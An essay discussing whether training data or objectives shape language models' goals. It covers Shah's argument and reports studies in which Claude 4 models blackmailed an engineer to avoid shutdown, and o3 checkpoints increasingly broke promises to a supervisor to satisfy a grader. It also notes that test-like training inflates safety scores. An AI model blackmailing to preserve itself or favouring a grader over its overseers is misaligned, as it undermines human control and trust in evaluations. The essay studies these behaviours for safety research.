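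Some of the evidence from Marks and colleagues fits Branwen's claim that models learn to imitate agents from text. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model went on to write that the goal was to make paperclips. This is a stock example from writing about dangerous AI, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Claude's later training encouraged it. They are unsure how complete their account is. Anthropic, where they work, says it is an open question whether later training also gives models goals "beyond plausible text generation".

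### Shah's argument about data

If a model's characters come from its training text, the choice of text should matter a great deal for safety. Rohin Shah, whose 2021 newsletter praised the essay, drew that conclusion from the scaling hypothesis and defended it in four steps:

1. If strong abilities come from abundant, nearly free data, then any competitive method for making AI safe will have to involve pretraining somewhere, though perhaps only in a model that judges another model's work.
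2. For any reasonable pretraining objective, some dataset exists, possibly a very strange one, that would produce a well-behaved model with no further training. For example, you could train a new model on the output of one that already behaved well.
3. If developers don't control the dataset, it hardly matters which simple objective they use. Choosing an objective takes perhaps tens of bits of information, while a dataset contains millions.
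4. A model trained to predict the next word is therefore not necessarily "trying" to predict it. Developers could have had it fill in missing words instead and got a similar model, so neither objective is a good guide to what the model would do in unfamiliar situations.

Shah considered the third step the weakest. A reader compared objectives to programming languages. You can write any program in either of two languages, but one may make a certain program much easier to write. Similarly, some objectives might make good behaviour much more likely even if every objective allows it. Shah agreed that the argument didn't rule this out, but still thought the choice of pretraining objective basically didn't matter.

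Counting bits is also a poor way to measure influence. Reversing the sign of a reward takes only one bit, and the resulting model would avoid whatever its developers meant to encourage.

Another reader thought the fourth step should make people more worried, because if we can't infer what a model is trying to do from its training objective, the model might have almost any goal, including one that would lead it to turn on its developers later. Shah found this reasonable and compatible with the argument.

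### Stories and advice

Anthropic has since tested how far data alone can change a model's conduct. In fictional scenarios, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think the models' safety training covered too little beyond ordinary chat, so the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining about AIs in dramatic stories. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

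The researchers gave a pretrained model extra documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why, and stories about AIs that behave well. They did not write the stories to be about blackmail. After some general chat training, the model blackmailed in 19% of trials, compared with 65% for a model not given the documents. In another experiment, the advantage lasted through reinforcement learning meant to make the model harmless.

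A cleaner comparison is between two models that both learned by imitating example conversations and differed only in the text they imitated. In both sets of conversations, the AI faced a temptation like those in the tests and resisted it. Training on ordinary responses reduced misconduct from 22% to 15%. Training on responses that tended to explain the AI's values reduced it to about 3%, and the results were similar when the researchers made the datasets equal in size.

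The most efficient data consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. Although these conversations did not resemble the tests, three million tokens of them worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios.

These results support Shah's view that data can greatly change behaviour when the objective stays the same. They don't show that data matters more than the objective, because Kutasov and colleagues didn't compare objectives. The researchers also warn that their methods can't replace good rewards, and they don't claim that the methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

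### Pleasing the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines the rewards used in reinforcement learning, where an automated grader scores the model's answers. A model may learn to do the task as its developers intended, or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, the two kinds of model behave identically.

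To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse. If the copies then differ in the direction of what the grader supposedly rewards, the model is giving that more weight than what the leadership supposedly wants.

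They tried this on saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
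| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The researchers found a similar trend with harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, the results changed comparatively little during the run.

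This counts against Shah's broader inference that analysing the reward won't tell us much about the systems people build. But Shah's detailed argument was about pretraining objectives, and o3 had also gone through a great deal of reinforcement learning. Data still mattered, since the invented documents moved the late version from 87% to 9%. Reinforcement learning seems to have made the model more inclined to do what the grader wants, while the documents gave it information about what that was.

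The experiment doesn't fully separate the objective from the data either, because the late version had also practised on more tasks. Højmark and colleagues studied one run of one model family, mostly on short coding problems, and had to adjust their documents extensively before the method worked reliably. They also can't tell whether the model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The result therefore doesn't settle whether there is a shoggoth behind the Assistant, but it weakens the comparison with physics for models trained by reward. Their training, unlike pretraining, scores them on the results of what they write.

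### What is a reassurance worth?

Branwen's most direct remark about risk in the 2020 essay is that the experts' public comments on AI risk are "meaningless", because the experts would have said the same things whether or not the scaling hypothesis was true.

The principle is sound. If you think there is a 20% chance that a danger is real, and an expert would reassure you 90% of the time either way, the reassurance should leave your estimate at 20%. But an expert who is biased towards calm can still provide evidence. If the expert would reassure you 90% of the time when there is no danger but only 60% of the time when the danger is real, your estimate should fall to about 14%.

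For Branwen's charge to hold, experts would have to be equally reassuring in both cases, and he can't show this by listing calm experts who turned out to be wrong. Some researchers did respond to evidence. Irpan, for example, forecast an earlier date for AGI after GPT-3. Branwen also conflates opinions about scaling with opinions about risk. Someone could accept the scaling hypothesis and think the risk is small, or reject it and worry about AI for other reasons.

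Branwen demands written predictions from sceptics, and these would help to settle the matter. He also asks how the world would look different if such systems were not on the way to AGI, and answers to that would help too. One could also check whether the same people changed what they said about risk after GPT-3, ChatGPT and the mathematical results of 2026. People who warn about AI should face the same check, because a warning they would have given whatever happened is no more informative than a reassurance given on the same terms.

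Safety tests can fail in the same way. A model that optimizes for its grader's approval may do well on an ordinary test for that reason alone, so a good score doesn't distinguish it from a model that behaves well even when ungraded. Training a model on situations like those in the test makes its score even less informative. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which then almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. In situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on the test-like situations.
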